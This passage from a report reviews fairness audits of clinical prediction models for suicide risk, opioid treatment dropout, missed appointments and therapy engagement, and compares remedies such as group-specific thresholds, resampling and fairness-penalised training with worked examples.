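The researchers ran 48 simulations, each with 40 batches of 1,200 patients, and made the model worse for uninsured patients and those on Medicaid from the 20th batch onwards. At the middle setting, the alarm caught the change in 40 of the 48 runs, after an average of 2.5 batches, or about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. Compared with the loosest setting, a stricter limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it caught 38 changes instead of 41 and took about twice as long to do so.

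The errors varied with the set of simulated patients, and the disease made little difference. The team had generated three sets for each disease. All 27 false alarms came from one set, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The same limit worked in one population and failed in another because the gap's normal variation differed between them. A service should therefore set its limit from its own data over a stable period and reset it when its patients change.

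Small groups are a problem here too. A batch of 1,200 people from the invented service would include about 48 members of B who go on to have a crisis, enough to detect only a gap of about 26 points or more. Checking B once a year with all the available cases would be more informative than a weekly alarm.

### What the audit report should contain

Few developers publish fairness audits of their models. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19 and found none that reported a fairness measure. Some compared AUCs between groups but didn't discuss what the differences meant for fairness. The review covered only two diseases and papers published up to 2023, so it can't show how common such audits are in mental health. A later search by the same researchers found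 five newer papers that used fairness measures, including one on postpartum depression.

Rountree and colleagues want TRIPOD, the standard checklist for reporting clinical prediction models, to cover fairness. They cite the 2015 version, but the 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, already has items for reporting performance with confidence intervals for important subgroups and for describing anything the developers did to make the model fairer. The EU's AI Act also requires the instructions for high-risk systems to include performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Roller and colleagues suggest a leaflet like the one in a box of medicine, with results by group, a description of the training data and warnings about groups with too little data.

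For the invented service, the central table of such a report would look like this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| People with the outcome | 800 | 400 |
| People flagged | 480 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 30% (27–33%) | 15% (11.5–18.5%) |
| PPV | 50% (46–54%) | 50% (41–59%) |
| False positive rate | 3.3% (2.9–3.7%) | 3.75% (2.8–4.7%) |

The report should also give the smallest gap in sensitivity that the data could reveal, here about 9 points, and a calibration chart for each group. It should state how the service defined the outcome, which dates the test data cover, why the threshold was set where it is, and how many people the auditor left out and why. It should also give the source of the race data. Of the 24 papers in the review that had such data, only six stated that patients had described their own race or ethnicity.

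Groups that are too small to judge should stay in the table, with their counts and the words "too few cases to tell". If the auditor removes them, a reader can't distinguish a group for which the model works well from one that nobody could check.

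## What audits have found by race, sex and age

Published audits have found different patterns. In one group of US health systems, models that predict suicide deaths missed far more Black than White patients, while models that predict suicide attempts ranked patients by risk about equally well in both groups. A model of dropout from opioid treatment made the opposite error, flagging Black patients much more often than White ones. Some of the largest gaps are between age groups, but few audits of suicide models compare them. Most of these differences can be explained by how many cases each audit had, what the records contained and where the threshold was set.

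### Suicide deaths after mental health visits

Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) describes a study led by the institute's researcher Yates Coley. Her team used the records of 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits by 1,433,543 people in seven US health systems between 2009 and 2017. They built two models to predict death by suicide within 90 days of a visit: a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They trained both models on half of the patients and tested them on the other half.

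The table shows the results when the threshold was set to flag the 10% of visits with the highest scores. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | White | No race or ethnicity recorded | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides within 90 days, per 10,000 visits | 2.65 | 5.71 | 0.56 |
| Visits that preceded a suicide, all data | 2,134 | 313 | 65 |
| Sensitivity, logistic regression | 62.2% (59.2–65.0%) | 27.5% (21.0–34.7%) | 10.0% (0–23.0%) |
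| Sensitivity, random forest | 52.8% (50.0–55.8%) | 29.3% (22.8–36.5%) | 6.7% (0–16.7%) |

For Black patients, the tenth of visits that the regression flagged contained about 10% of the visits that preceded a suicide, no more than a random tenth would. The regression's AUC was 0.828 for White patients and 0.599 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Both models performed well for Hispanic and Asian patients.

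The figure for Black patients is based on very few deaths. The test half of the data contained about 30 visits by Black patients that preceded a suicide, so 10.0% and 6.7% correspond to three and two visits. Each person who died had made an average of about four visits in the previous 90 days, so those 30 visits may represent only eight people. If the model had found one of the eight, the Wilson interval would run from about 2% to 47%, which is entirely below the figure for White patients. The gap is therefore very likely real, though its size is uncertain.

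The evidence for American Indian and Alaska Native patients is weaker. Only 21 of their visits preceded a suicide, and about ten of those visits were in the test half. The AUC of 0.599 has a published interval of 0.513 to 0.686, which is surprisingly narrow for so few cases.

The racial disparity remained when one of the models flagged only the top 5% of visits. The model found nearly half of the suicides among White patients but about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Coley told Psychiatric News that health systems should pause before using a model that performs badly for some racial or ethnic groups.

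### Smaller gaps for suicide attempts

Clinics were using different models from those in Coley's study. Kaiser Permanente's clinical models predict self-harm or suicide attempts, and Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute reports that an audit of the one in use in Washington State found no racial or ethnic disparity in performance.

*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a larger study in the same seven systems, supports that result. It compared a simple regression of about 100 inputs with random forests, neural networks and combinations of them that used about 1,500. The extra inputs were the timing and frequency of diagnoses, prescriptions and visits over five years. For suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist, the simple model's AUC ranged from 0.830 to 0.861 across groups of known race or ethnicity. The best complex model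 raised the AUC by at most 0.011 in any group.

A more complex model is unlikely to fix a racial gap on its own, and some complex models can make it worse. The random forest had an overall AUC of 0.846, almost the same as the other methods, but only 0.805 for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients and 0.823 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Other methods reached 0.844 in both groups. A developer who chose between the methods by overall AUC would have missed these differences.

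The models ranked women more accurately than men. The simple model had an AUC of 0.858 for women and 0.825 for men, and the most complex one had 0.865 and 0.843. The extra inputs did narrow this gap, by about a third.

The same researchers also modelled suicide deaths but did not calculate confidence intervals for Black, American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients because there were too few deaths. The published rates imply that fewer than ten visits preceded a death in each of these groups in the specialist test data, whereas about 2,100 visits by Black patients preceded an attempt. Their finding of similar performance across groups therefore doesn't establish whether the gap Coley reported was real.

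Small gaps also appeared in a model that used no demographic information. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* (Tsui, Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) followed 130,028 patients aged 12 to 17 at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The patients had filled in a depression questionnaire with nine standard questions and four more on past depression, daily functioning, recent suicidal thoughts and earlier attempts. Within a year of their last questionnaire, 549 had a first recorded suicide attempt.

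A model using all 13 answers had an AUC of 0.79 for Black and 0.82 for White adolescents, and 0.79 for girls and 0.75 for boys. Neither difference was statistically significant. But only 116 boys had attempted suicide, and the confidence intervals for the differences include AUCs up to 0.10 lower for boys and 0.06 lower for Black adolescents. These results rule out a gap as large as the one in Coley's study but not a moderate one.

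The model may have treated the groups similarly because every patient had answered the same questions. This gave it the same amount of information about everyone, unlike a model that relies on records of past care. However, people don't always disclose suicidal thoughts on questionnaires. Among the adolescents who went on to attempt suicide, 67.9% had reported no such thoughts on the standard question. Tsui and colleagues did not compare age groups, because patients completed the questionnaire at several ages.

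An audit in Massachusetts by Josselyn and colleagues, whose results by race rest on very few cases, is the exception among the attempt models. In three of their four tests, sensitivity for one sex was less than 70% of sensitivity for the other. The default threshold described earlier may explain part of this gap.

### A published model in a new population

A model that a health system adopts from elsewhere may not work for patients unlike those it was trained on. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* tested this at an Indian Health Service facility in the southwestern United States, with the approval of the White Mountain Apache Tribe. It covered 331,588 visits by the mostly American Indian patients mentioned earlier.

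The researchers tested a regression from the Mental Health Research Network, the group that developed the models from the seven health systems, and a random forest from Vanderbilt University. They compared both with existing practice, which they defined as a positive screening questionnaire, a recent diagnosis of suicidal thoughts or a past attempt.

| Suicide attempts within 90 days | Network model | Vanderbilt model | Existing practice |
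|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 (0.77–0.85) | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) | 0.66 (0.63–0.70) |
| Share of cases in the top 10% of scores | 51% | 20% | Not applicable |
| People to assess for each true case, at the sensitivity of existing practice (37%) | 50 | 172 | 39 |

The network model ranked patients much better than existing practice did, but it was no more efficient at the same sensitivity. Staff would have had to assess 50 people to find one true case, compared with 39 under existing practice, and the intervals overlap. The model's advantage is that a service with more capacity can lower the threshold to find more cases, which existing practice does not allow. With the model, a service could have found 70% of the cases by assessing 123 people for each one. Existing practice identified none of the suicide deaths.

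Both models predicted risks that were far from the observed rates. The researchers corrected this with recalibration, which changes the risk attached to each score but leaves the order of patients almost unchanged. This makes the predicted risks usable but can't fix poor ranking. The Vanderbilt model would still have placed only a fifth of the cases in the tenth of patients it ranked as highest risk.

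Part of the difference between the models comes from their inputs. Age was the most important input in the Vanderbilt model's original population but ranked twelfth in this one. Body mass index fell from third to 810th, and prescriptions for a common type of antidepressant fell from seventh to 825th. Diagnoses of depression and of drug or alcohol problems remained near the top in both models. The Vanderbilt model relied on hundreds of counts of administrative codes, which vary with how a hospital bills and prescribes, while the network's developers chose fewer inputs for their known links to suicide.

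In the Massachusetts audit, the network's models had AUCs of only 0.67 for primary care visits and 0.65 for mental health visits, although about 84% of the visits were by White patients. Two studies can't establish a rule, but it seems that differences in coding, referral and record-keeping can reduce a model's performance at least as much as differences in patients' race. A health system therefore can't infer from its patients' demographics whether a model will work.

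### Dropout from opioid treatment

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* is the most detailed audit of engagement models by race, ethnicity, age and sex. It used US records of 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes that ended between 2015 and 2019, in which adults received medication for opioid use disorder. Four types of model predicted premature discontinuation (mostly dropping out or losing contact), which happened in 54% of episodes, and staying for more than 180 days, which happened in 39%. The models used 25 facts known at admission, such as race, employment, housing, drugs used and source of referral.

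All four models were weak. The best, a set of boosted decision trees, had an AUC of 0.69 for predicting discontinuation. For race, the audit compared only Black and White patients because the other groups were small. The table shows results for the best model, calculated from the published figures.

| Premature discontinuation | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 53% | 60% |
| Share flagged | 44% | 70% |
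| Sensitivity | 56% | 79% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 57% |
| Positive predictive value | 68% | 68% |

Black patients who would have stayed in treatment were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be wrongly predicted to drop out. Yet the model had predictive parity, meaning its dropout predictions were correct equally often in both groups. This is a large-scale example, from real treatment data, of the conflict between fairness criteria that Chouldechova's equation describes.

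The base rates differ by only 7 percentage points, but the false positive rates differ by 27. The model flagged nearly half of all patients, which put its threshold where scores were closest together. Because the model separates dropouts from other patients poorly, most patients have similar scores, and a modest upward shift in one group's scores takes many of its members over the threshold.

If flagged patients get extra help, White patients are worse off, because the model misses 44% of White dropouts and 21% of Black ones. If flagged patients get a later place in the queue instead, Black patients who would have stayed are wrongly delayed far more often than White patients who would have stayed. The researchers describe the overprediction for Black patients mainly as a concern, but for voluntary outreach the missed White dropouts deserve at least as much attention.

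Black patients were also more likely than White patients to stay for over 180 days (43% versus 38%). A patient can both stay long and drop out, for example by leaving after seven months. The models overpredicted both outcomes for Black patients, with false positive rates for long stays 13 to 15 percentage points higher than for White patients. A clinic's scores could therefore mark the same Black patient as both a likely dropout and a likely long-stayer, and both scores would be more prone to false alarms than a White patient's.

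The largest gaps were by age. Half of the patients aged 55 or over stayed for more than 180 days, compared with 38% of those aged 25 to 54 and 35% of those aged 18 to 24. The models exaggerated this pattern. Their false positive rates were 33 to 46 percentage points higher for the oldest patients than for younger ones, and their sensitivity was 42 to 57 points higher. A service that reserved places for patients predicted to stay that long would give many of the places to older people and turn away most of the young adults who would have stayed.

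Gaps between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients were 11 to 19 points for discontinuation and 7 to 15 points for long stays. Gaps between men and women were under 3 points for both outcomes. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the work on episodes from 2020 to 2023, so it was not specific to the years before the pandemic.

Leaving race, ethnicity and age out of the inputs hardly changed the models' overall accuracy and did not close the gaps. Other inputs can act as proxies for them. Among the patients the best model wrongly classified as dropouts, 84% of Black patients and 73% of White patients were unemployed, and 30% of Black patients and 6% of White patients were over 55.

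The team then tried giving some training examples more weight, adding a fairness constraint during training, and setting group-specific thresholds. For the best model, these corrections reduced the racial gap in false positive rates for discontinuation from 27 points to 3.2, 4.5 and 1.4 respectively. Part of the improvement came from raising the rate for White patients, and group-specific thresholds sometimes raised it for both groups. These thresholds also worked badly on the neural network, where the racial gap was still 20 points. For long stays, that network's gap between age groups remained at 37 points. Giving some examples more weight widened the age gap for discontinuation in two of the four models, from 5.3 to 7.5 points in the best one. Auditors therefore need to recheck every group after a correction, not only the group it was meant to help.

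### Missed appointments

Most audits that compare missed-appointment models across groups come from outside mental health. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested a model that more than 142 healthcare organisations use, sold by Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. The test covered 92,457 adults with primary care appointments at 12 community clinics in north Texas, where patients missed 23% of appointments.

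| | AUC | Missed appointments predicted for every 100 that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.58 | 99 |
| Hispanic | 0.58 | 101 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 0.58 | 86 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 0.60 | 105 |
| Other or unknown | 0.53 | 127 |

The overall prediction was almost exactly right, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The model ranked Black patients about as poorly as it ranked everyone else, and it set Black patients' risks too low. If each group's error applied evenly, a Black patient with a true risk of 28% would get a prediction of about 24%, and someone in the last row with a true risk of 20% would get about 25%. With a threshold of 25%, the clinic would call the second patient but not the first, who needs the reminder more.

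Agovi and colleagues found that the model was more useful than calling everyone or calling no one only at thresholds between 20% and 30%. In that range, an error of a few percentage points can change whether someone gets a call. The researchers warn that, depending on the threshold, services may miss opportunities to reach some racial and ethnic groups.

This error is in the opposite direction from the one in opioid treatment, where models overpredicted dropout for Black patients. A clinic therefore can't assume that engagement models are always biased in the same way against the same group.

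Results for other populations are more encouraging but less detailed. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a model that predicts missed children's appointments with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.64 when using only each patient's past rate of missed appointments. According to its developers, the model also worked well for racial and ethnic groups with few patients in the data. If so, good information about each family may reduce differences in performance between groups, but the clinics and patients were too different from those in Texas for a direct comparison.

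### Therapy and digital programmes

Fewer audits cover psychological therapy, but the gaps they find can be large. Before correcting the NHS Talking Therapies models described earlier, Shipman and Ushakova found that sensitivity differed by more than 40 percentage points between age groups and more than 30 between ethnic groups.

In *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy*, Sapkota, Dear and colleagues (2026) studied 9,057 people who took a five-lesson online therapy course for depression and anxiety in Saskatchewan, Canada. About 65% finished it. Those who finished were 40 years old on average, and those who didn't were 35. Women made up 74% of both groups. Age, education, ethnicity and relationship status were more consistently linked to engagement than symptom severity was.

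A model built on intake forms risks being unfair even when its group averages are accurate. If the forms record little beyond age, education and ethnicity, the model will mostly separate groups and distinguish few people within them. It would put many young people on a list of likely dropouts, including some who would have finished.

Sapkota and colleagues trained their models on clients from 2013 to 2021 and tested them on clients from 2022 to 2024. The models slightly overpredicted completion and were poor at identifying people who would leave after one lesson or none. The researchers suggest adding information from the first weeks, such as logins and contact with a therapist. This might also improve fairness, because the models would use what clients have done as well as which groups they belong to. For example, they could distinguish a young client who logs in every day from a typical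 young dropout.

Gaps by age are hard to judge in small studies. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* used smartphone data from 95 people. Its anxiety model was right for 50% of participants aged 27 or under and 70% of older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the AUC was about the same in both groups, at 0.66 and 0.64. For depression, the AUC was higher among younger participants. With 47 or 48 people in each age group, the results are consistent with a large gap, no gap or a gap in the other direction.

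*Digital Monitoring of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Users Through Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* predicted whether people taking medicine to prevent HIV would keep answering online questionnaires. The AUC was similar across sexes and ages, but the model slightly underestimated engagement among women and younger people. If a service used the model to offer reminders, these groups would get more than they needed, which is a mild harm. The study included few women, so this small error is uncertain.

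### Why the gaps differ

An audit can show that a gap exists without showing its cause. Comparing several measures narrows down the cause, because each cause tends to push the results in a particular direction.

| Cause | Usual effect on the group | Pattern in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Few cases in the training data | The model ranks people in need too low | Low AUC, which may vary with the type of model |
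| Few cases in the test data | No consistent direction | Wide intervals, with gaps that change from one sample to the next |
| Thin records | People in need get scores close to the average | Low sensitivity, even where the base rate is high |
| A new population or record system | Scores are all too high or all too low | Reasonable AUC, poor calibration |
| Different risk factors | Some scores are too high and others too low | Low AUC that recalibration doesn't repair |
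| A higher base rate | More correct flags and more false alarms | Similar PPV, higher sensitivity and false positive rate |
| A lower base rate | Fewer correct flags and fewer false alarms | Similar PPV, lower sensitivity and false positive rate |

The difference between the results for deaths and attempts in the seven health systems suggests that having too few cases caused much of the gap Coley found. Black patients accounted for 65 of the 3,143 visits that preceded a suicide, or 2%, and White patients for 68%. Coley points out that standard methods maximise accuracy across the whole population, so the largest group dominates what the model learns. Attempts were far more common, which gave the later models enough cases from each group.

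As described earlier, death records may be missing some of Black patients' suicides, and diagnosis codes miss much self-harm. The similar AUCs for attempts are therefore good evidence about recorded attempts but weaker evidence about all attempts.

In Coley's data, patients with no recorded race or ethnicity had the highest suicide rate, more than twice the White rate. With the same threshold for everyone, that high rate should have raised sensitivity for this group, but their sensitivity was less than half that of White patients. This is the clearest sign that sparse records matter, because missing demographic details may mean that the health system had little information about these patients in general. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute gives a similar explanation for Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who face barriers to mental health care and are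 less likely to get a diagnosis when they reach it.

A low base rate could explain some, but not all, of the misses among Black patients, whose recorded suicide rate was about a fifth of the White rate. The models performed well for Hispanic patients, even though their rate was less than half the White rate. The models had a very poor AUC for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, whose rate was close to the White rate.

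Base rates are a much better explanation for opioid treatment, where PPV was equal and both error rates moved together. Neither explanation fits the Texas model. It had the same AUC for Black patients as for patients overall but underestimated their risk, which suggests its average predictions were set on a different population. If so, recalibration would help, but it would do little for the American Indian patients in Coley's study.

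The outcome a model predicts also determines which sex it ranks higher. In specialist clinics, 0.71% of visits by women preceded a suicide attempt within 90 days, compared with 0.55% of visits by men. For suicide deaths the order reverses, with 0.036% for men and 0.015% for women. A well-calibrated model of attempts will therefore tend to prioritize women for outreach, and a well-calibrated model of deaths will tend to prioritize men. Both models would be working correctly, and an audit of either against the outcome it was trained to predict would find little wrong.

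### Groups and outcomes with little evidence

Age is the most obvious omission from the main audits of suicide models, which compare races or sexes. The largest gaps in opioid treatment and in NHS therapy were between age groups. An audit by race and sex would not detect a model that ranked older people badly. Older adults may be the most important group to check, because self-harm codes were rare among older veterans in the data described earlier.

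The evidence on American Indian and Alaska Native patients comes largely from a few communities. The southwestern study covers one tribal setting and cautions against generalising from it, although it cites a study in Alaska that also found the network's model accurate. The southwestern study included only adults, but young people bear a larger share of the suicide burden in these populations than in the United States as a whole. Its results for deaths are very uncertain because only 18 people who died had a suitable visit in the 90 days before death.

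The Texas audit combined Asian, American Indian and Pacific Islander patients into one category with people of unknown race, and the opioid audit left out everyone who was neither Black nor White. The seven systems' health records held no information on gender identity or sexual orientation at the time, so nobody could check how the models performed for transgender, gay or bisexual patients.

Audits of combined characteristics are rarer still. The opioid researchers examined race together with age and with ethnicity, and found that their corrections also reduced the average false positive rate and narrowed the gaps across these smaller groups. Their data included hundreds of thousands of episodes. A suicide audit that divided the 65 visits by Black patients in Coley's data by sex and age would have very few visits in each group.

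## Ways to reduce a gap between groups, and what they cost

A service that finds a gap can narrow it in several ways, from reallocating places on its outreach list to collecting new information about patients. The quickest ways change who gets a call but keep the model's ranking. They don't make the model better at identifying who needs a call, so each person added from one group takes a place from someone in another. How many people in need the service misses as a result depends mostly on who is close to the cut-off.

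### Moving places between groups in Johnson County

Giving each group its own threshold takes the least work, and the best test of it in mental health outreach comes from Johnson County, Kansas. The county has worked with university researchers since 2016 to reach people with mental health needs before they return to jail. Its mental health centre already served people in jail, but often learned who needed help from forms they filled in on arrival, so the county wanted a system that would refer people before they were jailed.

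The researchers combined records from the mental health centre, the jail, the police and the ambulance service. They trained models to predict which residents with any history of mental health need, among those who had left jail in the past three years, would be booked into jail again within 12 months. About 12% were. Staff had room for 500 people every four months. The model's list contained more than four times as many future bookings as a random list would, but was only 12% better than ranking people by their number of bookings in the past year.

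Rodolfa and colleagues report that sensitivity was about 50% higher for white people than for everyone else. Compared with Black people alone, it was 40% to 100% higher, depending on the period. They closed the gap by dividing the 500 places between the groups.

1. Train the model on older records and use it to score a more recent cohort whose outcomes are already known.
2. Rank the people in each group by score. Next to each person, write the sensitivity the group would reach if its list ended there, which is the number of people with the outcome so far divided by the group's total.
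3. Merge the groups into one ranking, ordered by that sensitivity from lowest to highest.
4. Take people from the top until the list is full, and count how many came from each group.
5. Retrain the model on the newer records, score the current cohort, and take the same number of people from each group, starting with the highest scores. Break ties at random.

A group's sensitivity never falls as its list gets longer, so apart from ties, only one way of dividing the outreach places gives every group the same sensitivity. The last step carries over the number of people from each group instead of the cut-off scores, because scores drift over time and an old cut-off might produce a list of 400 or 700 people.

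Rodolfa and colleagues applied the correction to every model they had trained and tested the results on bookings between April 2018 and April 2019. PPV barely changed, falling by 0.0006 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. On a list of 500, that is an average loss of less than one correctly selected person, and most models gained or lost no more than four or five. Over ten test periods, the corrected lists were about as accurate as the uncorrected ones, and sensitivity for Black people was close to that for white people. These results come from past records; the county's later field trial tested the outreach itself.

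The results were less stable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort. Their gap with white people generally narrowed, but by an amount that varied considerably between periods. Small groups are prone to this because the second step divides by a small number. If a group had only 20 people with the outcome last year, one more or one fewer above the cut-off would change its sensitivity by five percentage points and also change its share of the places.

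*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) compared this procedure with most of the other remedies in the same four public programmes. Only the methods with group-specific thresholds removed the gaps consistently.

### When the exchange is free and when it is expensive

The invented service finds 30% of the people in need in group A and 15% in group B. Suppose it moves 100 places from A to B, and 40% of the people near the cutoff in each group will have a crisis. The list then loses 40 people from A who will have a crisis and gains 40 from B. Sensitivity becomes 25% in both groups (200 of 800 in A and 100 of 400 in B), and the service still finds 300 people in total.

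If only 30% of the people added from group B have the outcome, the service has to move 120 places from group A to group B to reach equal sensitivity, which is then 24% in both groups. Group A loses 48 correct flags and group B gains 36, so the list includes 288 people with the outcome instead of 300.

More generally, let *a* be the share of people leaving A's list who have the outcome, *b* the share of those joining from B, and *m* the number of places moved. Equal sensitivity requires

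(240 − a × m)/800 = (60 + b × m)/400

which gives m = 120/(a + 2b). The list loses m × (a − b) correct flags. The table keeps *a* at 40% and varies *b*.

| People joining from B who have the outcome | Places moved | Sensitivity in each group | People in need found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86 | 25.7% | 309 |
| 40% | 100 | 25% | 300 |
| 30% | 120 | 24% | 288 |
| 20% | 150 | 22.5% | 270 |
| 10% | 200 | 20% | 240 |

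In the first row, the correction finds more people in need than the original list. This happens when the model's scores for B are too low, so that people just below the cut-off in B are at higher risk than people just above it in A. Closing the gap then corrects for that error, with no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In the last row, the list loses 80 people in need from A and gains only 20 from B, which few services would want to defend. The balanced list used earlier needed only 80 moves because it assumed that half of the people near the cut-off in each group had the outcome.

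A service can estimate both shares before it moves anyone. It needs last year's outcomes for the people just above the cut-off in group A and just below it in group B.

The loss grows with each place moved from A to B, because the service removes people at higher and higher risk from A and adds people at lower and lower risk from B. The table treats this loss as constant. If scores are calibrated in both groups, a single threshold puts the people at the margin at the same risk in each, so the first exchange causes no expected loss. Suppose the risk at the margin starts at 40% in both groups and, with every 10 places moved, rises by one percentage point in A and falls by one in B. Equalizing sensitivity then takes about 105 places, and the service reaches about 11 fewer people in need. Closing half of the gap takes about half as many places, but the service reaches only about three fewer people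 in need, so a service that can't accept the full loss can still get much of the improvement with a much smaller one.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why the trade-off was so small in their four programmes. When there are few places and many people in need, people with the outcome are common near the cut-off in every group, so moving a few places between groups is enough. A longer list reaches further down the ranking, where fewer people have the outcome, so the service has to move many more places to find them. They also expect a larger trade-off when the model predicts much worse for one group than for another. Both are hypotheses, but the arithmetic for the invented service supports them.

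Group-specific thresholds also require the service to know each person's group, but patients with no recorded race had the highest suicide rate in the seven US health systems described earlier. Equalising sensitivity by race may widen a gap by sex or age, a possibility that Rodolfa and colleagues leave for future work. The law may also restrict group-specific thresholds, depending on the country and the characteristic.

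### Resampling and reweighting the training data

Another remedy is to resample the records that the model learns from. When most people with the outcome belong to one group, a model can learn to associate that group with risk and give low scores to everyone else. To counter this, developers can draw equal numbers of records from each group, both with and without the outcome.

Reeves, Bhat and Goldman-Mellor (2022), in *Resampling to address inequities in predictive modeling of suicide deaths*, tested resampling on 35.4 million visits to Californian emergency departments between 2009 and 2012. The models predicted from a single visit whether the patient would die by suicide by the end of 2013. About 0.1% of the visits were by patients who did.

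The researchers' ordinary method balanced visits by people who did and did not die by suicide, but ignored race and ethnicity. For the resampled training set, they drew 7,500 visits at random, with repeats allowed, for each combination of outcome and group. They set the thresholds so that both methods had a false positive rate of about 24% in training. The table shows the results for a logistic regression on patients who were not in the training data.

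| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by people who later died by suicide, per 100,000 | 161 | 48 | 47 | 62 |
| Sensitivity, ordinary training | 76% | 32% | 30% | 43% |
| Sensitivity, resampled training | 61% | 63% | 52% | 58% |
| False positive rate, ordinary training | 43% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| False positive rate, resampled training | 29% | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| AUC, ordinary training | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
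| AUC, resampled training | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Resampling shrank the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from about 47 points to 14, and it improved the other three types of model in the same way. It raised the scores of Black and Hispanic patients relative to White patients, much as a lower threshold for those groups would have done. Because the AUC hardly changed in any group, resampling did not make the model better at identifying which of these patients were at risk.

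Resampling also reduced the number of correct flags overall. Weighted by the number of visits in each group, the ordinary model flags about 25% of visits, including 66% of those by people who later died by suicide. The resampled model flags about 26% and finds 61%. Applied to the whole dataset, these rates imply about 4,200 fewer correct flags on visits by White patients and 2,100 more on visits by the other three groups. The loss is large because the list covers a quarter of all visits and the recorded rate of suicide is about three times as high among White patients as among the others.

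Bhat, Reeves and Goldman-Mellor (2021) explain in *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* why this resampling method resembles group-specific thresholds. In the resampled data, half of the visits in every group belong to people who died by suicide, so a patient's group alone does not predict their risk. With ordinary logistic regression, the predicted odds of suicide were about 3.3 times as high for a White patient as for a Black patient with an otherwise identical record. After resampling, the odds were almost the same.

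In a logistic regression, adding an amount *d* to one group's log-odds (the scale on which the model adds up its inputs) puts exactly the same people on the list as changing that group's threshold from *t* to

1/(1 + e^d × (1 − t)/t)

For example, if the threshold is 50% and *d* is 1, raising the group's scores has the same effect as lowering its threshold to 27%. A developer with a working logistic regression can therefore get much of the benefit without retraining it.

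Reweighting has the same effect on average as resampling, which picks records at random, but it uses every record. Each record gets a weight equal to a fixed number divided by the number of records in its group with the same outcome. In the invented service, with the fixed number set at 400, a person with a crisis gets a weight of 0.5 in group A and 1 in group B. A person without one gets 0.056 in A and 0.25 in B. Each combination of group and outcome then has the same total weight.

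Both methods distort the predicted risks, as balanced training did at UC Davis. Seyedsalehi and colleagues list this distortion among the methodological problems they found in suicide models. In the Californian example, a patient at average risk for their group would get a score of about 50%, but the real risk would be roughly 161 in 100,000 for a White patient and roughly 48 in 100,000 for a Hispanic patient. Staff therefore could not read the scores as probabilities. If a developer later recalibrated the scores within each group and kept a single threshold, the original gap would return.

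Results may also look better than they are. In the 2021 study, the gap in sensitivity for logistic regression fell to 2 points, compared with 14 in the later study. The 2021 study split its data by visit, which risks the overlap described earlier, while the later study split by patient. The two also used different thresholds, so the way they split the data may explain only part of the difference.

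In Johnson County, Lamba and colleagues tried six ways of resampling the training data to rebalance it, each by repeating records and by discarding them, and none removed the gap. Across the four programmes, resampling tended to work where leaving the protected characteristic out of the model also worked. The Californian suicide model relied heavily on race and ethnicity, so making them uninformative changed a great deal. In Johnson County, leaving race out made the models slightly less fair, which suggests that the gap came through other inputs. A developer can't easily tell in advance which situation applies, and would have to test several versions.

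### Adding a fairness term to training

Training normally looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. Developers can add a penalty for unfairness, so that the training process minimises

prediction error + λ × (gap in sensitivity between groups)

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developers will give up for a smaller gap. If λ is too low, nothing changes, and if it is too high, the model may shrink the gap by predicting badly for everyone. Dual ascent adjusts λ during training, raising it while the gap exceeds a chosen limit and lowering it once the gap is below that limit.

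Shipman and Ushakova added a controller of this kind to XGBoost to narrow the gaps in their NHS Talking Therapies models, which exceeded 40 points by age and 30 points by ethnicity. They used records of patients discharged between January 2024 and July 2025, including answers to a depression questionnaire and how these changed early in treatment. The fairness term cut the gap by up to 84% for age, about 50% for gender and 40% for ethnicity. The AUC range fell from 0.65–0.75 to 0.64–0.74.

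This is the most direct evidence that a fairness term can work in talking therapy, and the model ranked patients almost as well with it. The remaining gaps may still matter, since an 84% cut would reduce a 40-point gap to about 6 points, but a 40% cut would leave 18 points of a 30-point gap. The published abstract gives the reductions but not each group's sensitivity, so it doesn't rule out levelling down, where a gap narrows because sensitivity falls in the better-served group. The small loss of overall accuracy doesn't rule it out either, because accuracy also counts patients who would not have dropped out.

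The method suits a clinic that can help everyone above the threshold, for example with a text message. It works less well for a list of fixed length, because the fairness term equalises sensitivity at the threshold assumed in training, usually a score of 50%. Suppose 3,000 people in the invented service score above 50%, including 70% of the people in need in each group, but the service can call only the top 600. Training did not constrain how many of those 600 come from B, so the list could still include 30% of the people in need in A and 15% in B.

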